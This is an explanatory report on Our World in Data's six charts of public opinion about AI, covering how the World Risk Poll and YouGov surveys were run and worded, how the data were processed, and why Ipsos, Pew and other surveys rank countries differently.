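# Our World in Data's charts of public opinion on artificial intelligence

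## What are these charts, and where do their numbers come from?

Our World in Data is a free website that publishes charts and articles on large global problems. According to its *About* page, researchers at the University of Oxford contribute the content, and a non-profit organisation, the Global Change Data Lab, owns and publishes the site. Its staff tidy figures that other organisations have collected and redraw them as interactive charts, but they run no opinion surveys themselves. Most of the site's charts on artificial intelligence (AI) track things such as computing power, investment and patents, but a handful show what the public thinks.

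Max Roser, the founder of Our World in Data, explained why the site covers AI in *Artificial intelligence is transforming our world*, an essay first published in December 2022. He argues that a small group of technologists currently decides how AI gets built, and that the wider public should become informed and engaged. The site's small part is to help "enable a better-informed public conversation on AI".

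### The six opinion charts

In September 2025, Our World in Data's list of AI charts had 43 entries, including six on public opinion. Four use the World Risk Poll, a survey on risk and safety. The polling company Gallup conducts it for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity. The other two use surveys of Americans by YouGov, a polling company based in the UK. Both surveys come in waves, meaning rounds that repeat the same questions.

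| Chart | Survey | Who answered | Sample | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Views about AI's impact on society in the next 20 years, by country | World Risk Poll | People aged 15 and over | About 1,000 in most countries | 2021 wave |
| The same, by demographic group | World Risk Poll | People aged 15 and over | 154,195 in 2019; 125,911 in 2021 | 2019 and 2021 waves |
| Views about the safety of riding in a self-driving car, by country | World Risk Poll | People aged 15 and over | About 1,000 in most countries | 2021 wave |
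| The same, by demographic group | World Risk Poll | People aged 15 and over | 125,911 | 2021 wave |
| How worried Americans are about their work being automated | YouGov | US adults in work | 460 to 568 per wave | 11 waves, 14 January 2021 to 7 January 2026 |
| Views of Americans about robot vs. human intelligence | YouGov | US adults | 1,001 to 1,085 per wave | 11 waves, 7 January 2021 to 31 December 2025 |

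The best known of these charts is probably the country chart on AI's impact. It uses a question about whether AI will mostly help or mostly harm people over the next 20 years, which the rest of this report calls the help-or-harm question. In April 2026 the chart was still among the key charts on Our World in Data's AI page. But a chart page saved on 1 December 2026 has a list of related AI charts that includes the one on robot and human intelligence and none of the four World Risk Poll charts. The list also omits the chart on job automation, which may mean little, since these lists leave out the chart whose page they appear on. For example, an August 2025 copy of the automation chart's page, *How worried are Americans about their work being automated?*, lists the other five opinion charts but not the automation chart. Neither the 2025 list nor the 2026 one includes an opinion chart from Ipsos,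 a polling company that runs a large yearly survey on AI products.

### How the surveys reached people

Gallup adds the World Risk Poll's questions to its regular World Poll. The 2021 poll covered 121 countries and territories with about 94% of the world's population aged 15 and over, according to the methodology report from Lloyd's Register Foundation (2022). Gallup interviewed 3,000 people in India, 3,500 in China and 2,001 in Russia, but only about 500 each in Iceland and Jamaica. Interviewers telephoned people in 69 of the countries and territories and visited homes in the other 52. For home visits, they walked a fixed route from an assigned starting point, tried every third household, and picked one resident at random from a list of everyone there aged 15 or over.

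Gallup conducted the fieldwork for the four World Risk Poll charts from June 2021 to March 2022, finishing in Bangladesh. All the answers therefore came before ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022.

The 2019 wave was larger, covering 142 countries, with interviews between 8 May 2019 and 17 January 2020 (Oxford Commission on AI and Good Governance, 2020). The two waves share 119 countries, but Gallup draws a new sample of people each time. In 36 of the shared countries, it also switched from home visits to telephone interviews because of the pandemic. Lloyd's Register Foundation accepts that the switch made some kinds of people harder to reach, though weighting should partly correct for this. A modest shift in one of those 36 countries between 2019 and 2021 could therefore come from the change in method rather than a change in opinion.

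YouGov asks its two questions twice a year, surveying panel members who sign up and earn points for taking part. The data are valuable because the questions are repeated. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) points out that most surveys on AI capture only one moment, which makes real changes in opinion hard to follow. That update, from early 2026, said the next YouGov release was expected around the middle of the year. The site's data record for the robot question, last edited on 9 September 2026, still ended with the December 2025 wave.

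### What the interviewers asked

The charts show shortened versions of the World Risk Poll's questions that leave out important words. The full 2021 wording is in the questionnaire at the back of Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022).

Before asking the help-or-harm question, interviewers told people that some "machines or robots" can now think and decide things "on their own", and that this is commonly called artificial intelligence. They then asked whether AI "will mostly HELP or mostly HARM people in this country" over the next 20 years, and added, "If you don't have an opinion about this, please just say so." The form had six codes for the reply: mostly help, mostly harm, no opinion, neither, don't know and refused. The last three are in brackets, which usually means that interviewers may record an answer but don't read it out.

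The 2019 question was similar. The Next Web's *Study reveals big regional divides in views on AI risks* (2020) quotes the same description of machines that think and decide, but without the words "on their own", which the journalist may have cut.

The question appears in Our World in Data's data record, *World Risk Poll* (2023), as "Will Artificial Intelligence help or harm people in the next 20 years?", which omits three things from the original wording.

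The most serious omission from the short version is perhaps "in this country". Someone in Kenya might expect AI to make people in China or the United States better off but put Kenyans out of work. That person should answer "mostly harm", and a reader who sees only the short version will think the answer is about AI in general.

The description of AI has gone too. Interviewers did not ask about search engines or translation software; they asked about machines or robots that think for themselves, and for many people that must have called up something closer to a film than to a phone. Lloyd's Register Foundation calls the definition broad and warns that people's understanding of AI may vary widely. (Its own report misquotes the definition slightly, as machines that think "or" make decisions.)

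Finally, the short version of the question omits the invitation to have no opinion. More people tend to say they have no opinion when interviewers offer that option, so the wording partly explains the share without a view, which was 22% worldwide in 2021, not counting the "don't knows".

The chart leaves out less of the self-driving question. Interviewers asked people to suppose that computer-driven cars would arrive in the next few years, then asked whether they would "feel safe being driven in a car without a human driver, or not". The answer codes were yes, no, don't know and refused. The chart's version drops the supposition, so a question about a future car reads like one about the cars of 2021.

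The charts reproduce YouGov's questions almost word for word. On job automation, YouGov asks working adults how worried they are, if at all, that "your type of work could be automated within your lifetime". They can choose very worried, fairly worried, not very worried, not worried at all, or don't know. The question does not mention AI or the loss of one's own job. The chart misprints "if at all" as "if it all". The August 2025 version was also wrongly labelled "All adults", although only people in work answer the question. The current record, Our World in Data's *How worried are Americans about being automated out of a job?* (2026), has the label "All working adults".

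YouGov's question about robots, as printed on its *Robot intelligence* page, is "Which ONE, if any, of the following statements do you MOST agree with?" The choices are that most robots are already more intelligent than humans, that robots will be able to become so in the future, that they never will, "none of these" and "don't know". The question does not define a robot or intelligence.

### From the data file to the chart

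For the World Risk Poll charts, Our World in Data downloaded the full 2021 data file from the Lloyd's Register Foundation's website on 26 June 2023. Its staff selected the two AI questions and calculated the share of people who gave each answer.

They then merged some of the answers. The help-or-harm charts combine "don't have an opinion" and "don't know" as "No opinion or don't know", and keep refusals separate. In reporting the same replies, Lloyd's Register Foundation keeps "no opinion" separate and combines "don't know" with refusals. These categories therefore don't match between the two publications, although "mostly help" and "mostly harm" do.

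The labels for the self-driving question are muddled. In the country data described in Our World in Data's *World Risk Poll* (2023), an indicator named "Refused" is supposed to count people who refused or said "don't know". But it has values for only about 70 countries, and it is unlikely that nobody in the other 50 or so said "don't know". The description is probably wrong, then, and the indicator counts only refusals. This affects a small part of the chart, but not the shares of people who would or would not feel safe.

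The results went into two datasets, one by country and one by group. The group dataset gives results for men and women, four age bands, three levels of education, six kinds of employment status, five income bands and 15 world regions. Gallup sets the income bands within each country, so the "richest 20%" includes people in poor countries whose incomes would look low elsewhere. Because the country and group data are separate, the charts cannot show, for example, how young Nigerians differ from old ones.

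The last step is to prepare the metadata, the names and descriptions published with the numbers, which include the shortened questions. Staff may add or adapt metadata, according to a standard note on the site's data pages, such as Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026). The site's data processing code is public, in a repository named *etl*, so outsiders can check the work.

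The YouGov data needed less handling, except for the robot question. YouGov rounds the percentage for each answer to a whole number separately, so the total can come to 99 or 101. Since 2026, Our World in Data has rescaled the shares to total exactly 100, according to its *Robots will surpass human intelligence in the future* (2026). For example, if the five answers in one wave are 15, 40, 24, 6 and 16, they total 101. Multiplying each by 100/101 gives 14.85, 39.60, 23.76, 5.94 and 15.84, which total 100 except for a small rounding error.

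The metadata label this rescaling "major" processing, where the 2025 version of the data had "minor", but the effect is tiny. The chart shows whole numbers, so the 39.60 appears as 40 again, and only an answer with about half the total or more can change by even one point. Rescaling also doesn't restore the decimals that YouGov rounded away.

### Weighting and margin of error

No sample matches its population exactly, so pollsters weight the answers. If women are half of a country's adults but only 40% of the people interviewed, each woman's answer counts 50/40 = 1.25 times and each man's counts 50/60 = 0.83 times. Gallup first corrects for unequal chances of selection, since a person who lives alone is more likely to be picked than someone in a household of six. It then adjusts the sample to match census figures for sex, age and, where it has good data, education or social status. YouGov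 weights by age, gender, race, education, region, party and income.

A single country's percentage needs only the national weight, but results for a region or the whole world need a further one. Each of the 3,500 people surveyed in China represents far more adults than each of the thousand surveyed in Estonia, so Lloyd's Register Foundation multiplies each answer by the number of people it represents. China and India therefore strongly affect the population-weighted result. In an average of country percentages, Estonia and China would count equally. Our World in Data's metadata do not specify which weight its group charts use, and the choice could change their figures.

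The margin of error is the range around a percentage that chance in drawing the sample could produce. At the usual 95% level the formula is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of people interviewed. The margin is widest when p is one half. For 1,000 people it is then 1.96 × √(0.25/1,000), or 0.031: about 3 points either way. For the smallest of YouGov's samples of workers, 460 people, it is 4.6 points.

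These margins are best cases, because they assume a simple random sample. Weighting makes a sample less precise, so Lloyd's Register Foundation multiplies the margin by the square root of a "design effect". For the United States in 2021, the design effect was 1.53, which raises the margin from 3.1 points to 3.8. The margin was 5.1 points for Italy and 5.5 for Jamaica. When two countries each have a margin of 3.8 points, a gap of less than about 5 points between them could easily be due to chance.

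In countries where interviewers visit homes, even the published margins of error are too small. Interviewers there question eight or ten people in each neighbourhood, and neighbours tend to be alike. The foundation gives an example with ten people per cluster and a mild resemblance between them, which produces a further design effect of 1.9. If that held for Kenya, its published margin of 3.7 points would grow to about 5.

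A formula of this kind doesn't account for the people who never answered. The median response rate was 86% in Southern Africa, where all interviews were face to face, 6% in Northern America and 4% in Northern and Western Europe. Weighting can give a sample the right share of young women or graduates, but it doesn't show whether the few Europeans who agreed to a telephone interview feel the same way about AI as the rest. A similar doubt applies to YouGov's volunteers, for whom the margin of error is only a rough guide.

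## What do the World Risk Poll charts show about countries and groups?

In 2021, 39% of people worldwide thought that AI would mostly help people in their country over the next 20 years, and 28% thought that it would mostly harm them, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation. About 22% said they had no opinion, and 8% did not know or refused to answer. Only 2% said "neither", the answer one would expect from someone who thought the good and the bad would roughly balance.

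The 2019 result was similar. Lloyd's Register Foundation (2019) reported 41% for "mostly help" and 30% for "mostly harm", and grouped the other 29% together. The 2019 wave covered more countries. In the countries that both waves covered, "mostly help" fell from 40% to 39% and "mostly harm" fell from 30% to 28%.

### The age of the data

These answers predate ChatGPT. In its report on the 2021 wave, the Foundation suggested that many people at the time knew AI mainly through voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa.

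Gallup ran the poll again in 2023 and 2025, but Our World in Data (2023), last updated in May 2026, has only the 2019 and 2021 answers. The later waves may not have repeated the question, because each wave combines a core of repeated questions with modules that change (Lloyd's Register Foundation, 2025). *Road Accidents Remain World's Top Perceived Safety Risk* (Vigers) mentions seven risks that interviewers in the 2023 wave asked people how worried they were about, and AI is not among them. However, the help-or-harm question was also separate from the list of everyday risks in 2019, so it could have been asked in 2023. The 2025 questionnaire also mixed old and new questions, according to *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology* (Lloyd's Register Foundation, 2026). The Foundation expects to release more reports, so newer results could still appear.

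### The world result without China

China has roughly a fifth of the world's adults, so it has about the same share of the weight in the world figures. In *Global Attitudes Towards AI, Machine Learning & Automated Decision Making*, Neudert, Knuutila and Howard (2020) analysed the 2019 wave for the Oxford Commission on AI and Good Governance. They found that 40% of people worldwide answered "mostly help" and 30% "mostly harm", compared with 59% and 9% in China.

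To take China out, subtract its contribution from the world figure and divide by the four fifths that remain. For "mostly harm" this gives

(30 − 0.2 × 9) / 0.8 = 35.25

or about 35%. For "mostly help" the sum is (40 − 0.2 × 59) / 0.8, which also comes to 35.25. Optimists led pessimists by ten points with China, and the lead vanishes without it.

In 2021, 56% of respondents in China said AI would "mostly help" and 13% said it would "mostly harm". The same method gives about 35% and 32% for the rest of the world. Lloyd's Register Foundation's comparison of people who had and had not experienced discrimination provides a rough check, because it excluded China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where Gallup could not ask about discrimination. Among people who had experienced it, 35% expected help and 35% expected harm. Among those who had not, the figures were 33% and 32%. Both pairs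 are close to the calculated result.

The 39% is still a fair estimate for the world's population, since so many people live in China, but it doesn't reflect opinion in a typical country well.

### Regions in 2019

The 2019 figures in this table come from Neudert and colleagues.

| Region, 2019 | Mostly help | Mostly harm | Neither | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Asia | 59% | 11% | 12% | 18% |
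| Africa | 41% | 31% | 16% | 12% |
| North America | 41% | 47% | 12% | 0% |
| Europe | 38% | 43% | 15% | 5% |
| Middle East | 38% | 33% | 19% | 10% |
| Southeast Asia | 37% | 25% | 21% | 17% |
| Central Asia | 36% | 34% | 17% | 13% |
| South Asia | 31% | 33% | 17% | 19% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 26% | 49% | 19% | 6% |

The "neither" column in Neudert and colleagues' data is probably mislabelled. It includes at least 12% of people in every region, whereas only 2% of people worldwide said "neither" in 2021. Neudert and colleagues have no column for "no opinion", so they most likely counted those answers as "neither".

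The Americas were the most pessimistic part of the world in 2019, with generally 40% or more of respondents in each country answering "mostly harm". In Europe, pessimism was highest in Belgium, at over 50%, and was also high in Spain, Portugal and Greece. Lloyd's Register Foundation found that people were more likely to expect harm from AI in countries where trust in scientists was low. This is a pattern among countries, so it doesn't show that the individuals who distrusted scientists were the ones worried about AI.

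### Regions in 2021

For 2021, Lloyd's Register Foundation divided the world into 15 regions. The last column of this table is "mostly help" divided by "mostly harm", so a figure above 1 means optimists outnumbered pessimists.

| Region, 2021 | Mostly help | Mostly harm | All other answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Asia | 57% | 13% | 30% | 4.4 |
| Northern/Western Europe | 48% | 27% | 25% | 1.8 |
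| Southern Europe | 44% | 35% | 21% | 1.3 |
| Australia and New Zealand | 43% | 26% | 31% | 1.7 |
| Eastern Europe | 38% | 27% | 35% | 1.4 |
| Northern America | 33% | 34% | 33% | 1.0 |
| Central Asia | 33% | 28% | 39% | 1.2 |
| Southeastern Asia | 33% | 27% | 40% | 1.2 |
| Middle East | 32% | 32% | 36% | 1.0 |
| Southern Asia | 31% | 36% | 33% | 0.9 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 30% | 34% | 36% | 0.9 |
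| Central/Western Africa | 30% | 37% | 33% | 0.8 |
| Southern Africa | 24% | 37% | 39% | 0.6 |
| Northern Africa | 23% | 33% | 44% | 0.7 |
| Eastern Africa | 22% | 51% | 27% | 0.4 |

People in poorer countries were somewhat more likely to expect harm from AI. The share was 35% in low-income countries and 34% in lower-middle-income ones, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *People and countries with lower incomes most wary of potential harms*, compared with 28% worldwide. Among Southern Asia and the four African regions, only Eastern Africa had a majority expecting harm, and the share in the others was between 33% and 37%. The Foundation's press release, *The world is split on its trust in artificial intelligence*, overstates these results by describing "clear majorities" in all five regions.

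### Why the two waves are hard to compare

East Asia was by far the most optimistic region about AI in both 2019 and 2021. Elsewhere, opinion shifted a great deal between the two waves, even though the world total barely changed. In 2019 more Europeans expected AI to harm than to help, but by 2021 optimists outnumbered pessimists in all three European regions. Optimists had a ten-point lead in Africa in 2019, but pessimists led in each of its four regions in 2021.

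It seems unlikely that two continents simply traded places in two years. Part of the explanation may be the question. In 2019, interviewers asked about AI in a list that also contained genetically modified food and nuclear power. In 2021 AI had a question to itself, and the description of it gained the words "on their own". (So The Next Web quoted the 2019 description correctly.)

In North America, the share of people answering "mostly harm" fell from 47% to 34%, and the share answering "mostly help" fell from 41% to 33%. The share who gave neither answer rose from 12% to 33%. The balance between optimists and pessimists hardly changed, which suggests that the fall in "mostly harm" reflects a change in how people answered rather than growing confidence.

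The list of countries also changed. Ethiopia, one of Africa's most populous countries, was in the 2019 wave but not the 2021 one. Gallup's switch from home visits to telephone calls in 36 countries could have affected the results, as could the pandemic. But none of these obviously explains why Europe became so much more hopeful, and some of the change may be real.

To explain the differences between countries, Lloyd's Register Foundation suggests that people like a technology more when their country leads in it, because they stand to gain more, while countries that adopt it late are merely customers. This fits the 2021 regions fairly well, except in the United States, where 32% expected AI to help and 34% expected it to harm. It fits the 2019 regions badly, since pessimists outnumbered optimists in North America and Europe, and optimists outnumbered pessimists in Africa. The explanation may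 be right, but the pattern appears in only one of the two waves, so it is weak evidence.

### The most and least optimistic countries

Lloyd's Register Foundation lists the ten countries where the share of people answering "mostly help" exceeded the share answering "mostly harm" by the most percentage points in 2021. The ratios in this table are calculated from the rounded percentages.

| Country, 2021 | Mostly help | Mostly harm | Difference (points) | Ratio |
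|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 70% | 15% | 55 | 4.7 |
| Japan | 62% | 13% | 49 | 4.8 |
| Finland | 67% | 19% | 48 | 3.5 |
| Sweden | 58% | 14% | 44 | 4.1 |
| China | 56% | 13% | 43 | 4.3 |
| Germany | 59% | 20% | 39 | 3.0 |
| Norway | 56% | 18% | 38 | 3.1 |
| Estonia | 57% | 20% | 37 | 2.9 |
| Denmark | 54% | 18% | 36 | 3.0 |
| Iceland | 48% | 14% | 34 | 3.4 |

Countries in Eastern Africa were at the other end. In Tanzania 62% expected AI to do harm, and in Kenya and Uganda 57% did. No more than 25% in any of the three expected it to help, so pessimists led by at least 37 points in Tanzania and at least 32 in the other two. These gaps are too large for the margin of error to explain, even though home visits make it wider.

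Further up the list, a country's exact place depends on the ranking method. Lloyd's Register Foundation's report uses the difference, but its graphic *Will AI help or harm us?* (2023) uses the ratio. The two methods treat non-substantive answers differently, which can reverse the order of two countries.

Suppose that in country A 20% say "mostly help", 10% say "mostly harm" and 70% have no view, while in country B the figures are 55%, 35% and 10%. Country A looks more optimistic by the ratio of "mostly help" to "mostly harm", which is 20/10 = 2.0 in A and 55/35 = 1.6 in B. Country B looks more optimistic by the difference between the two shares, which is 10 points in A and 20 in B.

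The ratio ignores everyone without a view. The difference depends on the ratio and also on how many people chose a side:

difference = s × (r − 1)/(r + 1)

where s is the share who said either "help" or "harm" and r is the ratio. For A this is 30 × 1/3 = 10 points. For B, s is 90, which more than makes up for the lower ratio.

The real countries also change order when ranked by ratio. Iceland rises from tenth to sixth among the ten, because 36% of Icelanders had no opinion or didn't know and few expected harm. Finland drops from third to fifth. Japan moves just ahead of South Korea, though their ratios are too close to rank reliably from rounded percentages. Rounding also explains why Visual Capitalist, the publisher that worked on the graphic with the Foundation, gives China a ratio of 4.5 when the rounded figures produce 4.3.

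Either measure is reasonable, but the ratio is less reliable when few people expect harm. With a simple random sample of 1,000, the margin of error for country A's "mostly harm" figure is about two points, so its ratio could be anywhere from 1.7 to 2.5.

### Differences between groups

In 2021, women were less optimistic than men about AI but hardly more pessimistic. Lloyd's Register Foundation found that 35% of women and 42% of men expected AI to mostly help, while 29% of women and 27% of men expected it to mostly harm. Most of the remaining difference comes from women being more likely to have no opinion. The Foundation's country data show a stronger version of this pattern in Denmark, where 46% of women and 63% of men expected help, 20% of women and 16% of men expected harm, and 32% of women and 20% of men had no opinion.

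The gap was wider between people with and without internet access. Worldwide, 44% of people with access expected AI to mostly help, compared with 28% of those without it. The shares expecting it to mostly harm were 26% and 32%, and 5% of people with access didn't know or refused to answer, compared with 15% of those without. The Foundation suggests that using digital technology makes people more comfortable with AI. That may be true, but people without internet access live disproportionately in Africa and Southern Asia, where opinion was more negative in 2021, so a worldwide comparison can't separate the effect of being offline from the effect of where people live.

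People with more education were more optimistic, but the size of the effect is hard to judge. Of those with primary schooling or less, 34% expected AI to help. Among people in this group who had internet access, 43% did, almost the same as the 44% for everyone with access. China probably accounts for some of this similarity, because Eastern Asia was by far the most optimistic region and 55% of people there had primary schooling or less.

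Views of AI differed as much by religion as by internet access. Among people who said religion was important in their daily lives, 32% expected AI to help and 34% expected it to harm. Among those who said it was not, the figures were 48% and 21%. China also inflates this world gap, since only 17% of people in Eastern Asia called religion important. But there is a gap within the United States too, where 25% of more religious people expected AI to help, compared with 43% of the others. Differences between countries can't explain the gap among Americans, although age or politics might.

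Experience of discrimination made little difference worldwide, but in 16 countries the share answering "mostly harm" was at least 10 percentage points higher among people who had experienced discrimination over race, nationality, skin colour or sex. These included Norway, Denmark and Sweden, which were among the most optimistic countries. In Norway and Denmark, 26% of people who had experienced discrimination answered "mostly harm", compared with about 15% of everyone else. In Sweden, the figures were 21% and 11%.

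Age seems to matter less. In Our World in Data's group chart, younger people are only modestly more optimistic than older people. The Foundation's report has no age figures for this question. It also doesn't compare richer and poorer people within countries, so its finding about income applies only to differences between countries.

A breakdown by occupation is available only for 2019. Neudert and colleagues found that 47% of executives and officials expected help from AI and 36% expected harm. Among construction and manufacturing workers, 35% expected help and 42% expected harm. The figures for farmers, fishermen and other agricultural workers were 38% and 28%, and a large share gave no view. Executives were slightly more optimistic than agricultural workers when measured by the difference between the two shares (11 points to 10), but slightly less optimistic when measured by their ratio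 (1.3 to 1.4).

These gaps are small compared with those between countries. The share answering "mostly help" ranged from 70% in South Korea to 25% or less in Tanzania, Kenya and Uganda. Worldwide, it differed by no more than 16 points by internet access or religion.

### Self-driving cars

The self-driving question had a much clearer result. In 2021, 27% of people worldwide said they would feel safe in a car without a human driver, 65% said they would not, and 8% didn't know or refused to answer. In every country, more people said they would feel unsafe than safe.

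Denmark had the highest share of people who would feel safe in a self-driving car, at 45%, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation. The United Arab Emirates and Afghanistan followed at 44%, Italy at 43%, and Spain and Kyrgyzstan at 41%. Chance could easily have decided which country came first, because the gaps are so small. The lowest shares were 8.4% in Indonesia, 11.2% in Zambia and 11.3% in Gabon, according to the foundation's *Majority of world's population feel self-driving cars are unsafe*. The Philippines apparently had the largest share who would not feel safe, at 88%, compared with 86% in Indonesia, according to the foundation's *Globally, nearly two thirds of people would not feel safe*. Which country is least trusting therefore depends on which of the two answers is used.

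People with more education were more likely to say they would feel safe in a car driven by a computer. The share was 25% among people with primary schooling or less, 28% among those with secondary education and 35% among those with post-secondary education. At each level, it was at least nine percentage points higher among people with internet access. People who were very worried about road accidents were less likely to say they would feel safe than those who weren't worried (24% compared with 30%). Afghanistan had one of the widest gaps between the sexes, with 54% of men and 34% of women saying they would feel safe.

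Most of the countries that were most hopeful about AI were not among those most willing to ride in a self-driving car. Only Denmark and Sweden are in the top ten on both questions. Majorities in South Korea, Japan, Finland, Germany and China expected AI to help, but none of these countries is in the top ten for self-driving cars, where the lowest share was 38%, in Iran and Nepal. Afghanistan and Nepal are in that top ten even though more people in their region, Southern Asia, expected AI to harm than to help.

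The questions are different enough that a person can expect AI to help their country over the next 20 years and still not want to ride in an early driverless car. The world figures don't show how many people hold both views. Visual Capitalist writes as if only 27% of the people who expect AI to help would be comfortable in a self-driving car, but the 27% is a share of all respondents.

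## Why do other surveys rank countries differently?

Some of the countries that looked most worried about AI in the World Risk Poll look the most hopeful in other surveys. Lloyd's Register Foundation summed up the poll's 2021 results as "Optimism in Tech Hubs, Distrust in Low-Income Regions", and in the 2019 wave Latin America and the Caribbean was the most worried region. Yet according to Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), people in Asia and Latin America are more likely to see benefits in AI, while Europeans and North Americans are more likely to feel nervous.

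In the World Risk Poll, for example, 36% of men and 30% of women in Southeast Asia expected AI to mostly help, both below the world figures, according to Roupakia's *Artificial intelligence in Southeast Asia*. But in the 2025 Ipsos survey, four of the five most positive countries were in Southeast Asia.

### The Ipsos AI Monitor

Ipsos has run its AI Monitor since late 2021, and the 2026 wave covered 32 countries. For the 2025 wave, Ipsos (2025) surveyed 23,216 people in 30 countries between 21 March and 4 April. Everyone answered online except in India, where about 1,800 of the 2,200 respondents were interviewed in person. Ipsos surveyed about 1,000 people each in countries such as Brazil and the United States, but about 500 each in more than half of the 30.

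Ipsos considers 17 of its samples representative of adults under 75. In 12 other countries, including Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico and South Africa, it warns that respondents are more urban, more educated or richer than the population, and that the results show the views of "connected" people. The Indian sample is urban.

The Monitor's best-known result is the share of people who agree that "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks". The headline number is an average of the countries' results, not weighted by population.

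That average was 52% in 2022, 54% in 2023 and 55% in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review of AI by a Stanford University institute. For 2025 it gives 59%, but Ipsos's figure is 56%. Stanford HAI also had data for China, which Ipsos left out of its report, but that can't fully explain the difference, because even if every Chinese respondent had agreed, the average would have been (30 × 56 + 100)/31, or about 57%. The 59% looks too high, unless Stanford HAI calculated it differently.

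The list of countries also changes from year to year. In the 30 countries of the 2025 report, average agreement rose from about 54% in 2024 to 56% in 2025. Agreement then fell in 17 of the 28 countries surveyed in both 2025 and 2026. Ipsos says attitudes have not shifted much since a sudden change between the 2022 and 2023 waves, when ChatGPT arrived. The share of people who said AI products make them nervous rose from 39% to 52% between those waves.

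Agreement varies much more between countries than over time. In 2025, it was highest in Indonesia (85%), Thailand (78%) and Singapore (73%), and lowest in Canada (40%), France and Belgium (both 41%) and the United States (42%). Ipsos gives a margin of error of plus or minus 3.5 points for a sample of 1,000 and 5 points for a sample of 500, so the differences among the bottom four are too small to rank them reliably.

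### Pew's 25 countries and Public First's 15

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports the answers from 25 countries in the first half of 2025. Across these countries, a median of 34% of adults were more concerned, 42% felt both equally and 16% were more excited.

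In Pew's survey, about half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 16% in South Korea. Pew telephoned people in 13 countries, mostly rich ones, and interviewed people face to face in 10 others, including Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. It surveyed Australians through a panel it describes as probability-based, and Americans through a panel it recruits from a random sample of home addresses.

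Public First, a British research firm, polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, asking among other things whether AI would make society better or worse. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* described the survey in June 2026. Nigeria had the most positive balance of answers, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. The United States and Canada had the most negative, followed by France, the United Kingdom and Germany.

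Brazil and the United States show how much the choice of survey matters.

| Survey | Brazil | United States |
|---|---|---|
| World Risk Poll, 2021 | 30% mostly help, 34% mostly harm (all of Latin America and the Caribbean) | 32% mostly help, 34% mostly harm |
| Ipsos, 2025 | 58% agree that benefits exceed drawbacks, 28% disagree | 42% agree, 41% disagree |
| Pew, 2025 | 10% more excited, 48% more concerned, 37% equally both | 10% more excited, 50% more concerned, 38% equally both |
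| Public First, 2026 | Fourth most positive of 15 countries | One of the two most negative |

According to Pew, Brazilians and Americans feel almost exactly the same about AI, and the World Risk Poll shows little difference between Latin America and the United States. Brazilians are far more positive than Americans in the other two surveys.

### Who answers

Online samples probably explain part of the conflict. Of the 13 countries where Ipsos found the most agreement in 2025, all but South Korea had samples that Ipsos describes as urban or "connected". Across all 30 countries, agreement averaged about 67% in the 13 with such samples and about 48% in the 17 with representative ones.

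People who use the internet heavily tend to like AI more. Poushter and colleagues found that 20% of Greeks who were online almost constantly were mainly concerned, compared with 52% of those online less often. Age makes a large difference in Brazil, where 32% of adults under 35 were mainly concerned, compared with 60% of those aged 50 and over. Among Americans, the shares were 47% and 54%. Pew would have found Brazilians much less worried than Americans if it had interviewed only young adults, and slightly more worried if it had interviewed only older ones.

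Ipsos weights its samples so that young people aren't overrepresented, but the older Brazilians who join an online panel may well be keener on technology than those who don't.

Polling only people with internet access isn't enough on its own to move Latin America ahead of Europe. In Lloyd's Register Foundation's *A Digital World* (2022), 30% of Latin Americans expected AI to help, compared with 48% of people in Northern and Western Europe. People with internet access were 16 points more likely than those without it to expect help. If the same gap existed in Latin America and exactly half of people there were online, 38% of those online and 22% of the rest would have expected help. More than half were online, which would bring the online figure closer to the overall 30%, so a poll of only those people would have found at most about 38%. Ipsos respondents are also unusually urban and educated,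 which could raise the figure somewhat.

Argentina's results also suggest that unrepresentative samples are only part of the explanation. Ipsos considers its Argentine sample representative, yet 57% of Argentines agreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, almost the same share as in Brazil. In Ireland, where the sample was "connected", only 48% agreed.

A larger survey found a pattern similar to Ipsos's. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG questioned 48,340 people in 47 countries online, and Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports greater trust and acceptance of AI in emerging economies. Nigerian respondents were disproportionately urban and educated, but the differences between countries remained after the researchers controlled for age and education, according to Stanford HAI. The pattern is therefore less likely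 to come only from having too many graduates in the sample, but graduates who fill in online surveys may still differ from those who don't.

Sampling also can't explain why some rich countries rank so much lower in the Ipsos survey. In Sweden, for example, where Ipsos calls its sample representative, 58% of World Risk Poll respondents expected AI to mostly help, but only 43% of Ipsos respondents in 2025 saw more benefits than drawbacks.

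### What people are asked

"AI" means something different in each survey. Gallup asked about thinking robots and the next 20 years. Ipsos asks about products and services that use AI, which might bring to mind a translation app or a chatbot. Pew asks about the growing use of AI in daily life. The same person could give Ipsos a positive answer and give Pew and Gallup negative ones.

The best evidence that wording changes the ranking comes from the Ipsos survey itself, where the same people answered several questions. In South Korea, 67% agreed in 2025 that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, the seventh-highest share of the 30 countries. But when Ipsos asked what AI would do to the job market over the next three to five years, South Korea was the most pessimistic of the 30, with only 14% expecting it to improve and 53% expecting it to get worse. In Brazil, 40% expected the job market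 to improve and 25% expected it to get worse.

Agree-or-disagree statements cause another problem. Ipsos asks separately whether AI products make people excited and whether they make them nervous, and many respondents say yes to both. In India, 65% were excited and 65% were nervous, compared with 79% and 58% in Thailand and 46% and 29% in Japan. Some people do feel both emotions, but others may tend to agree with whatever they read, and this habit could be more common in some countries than in others.

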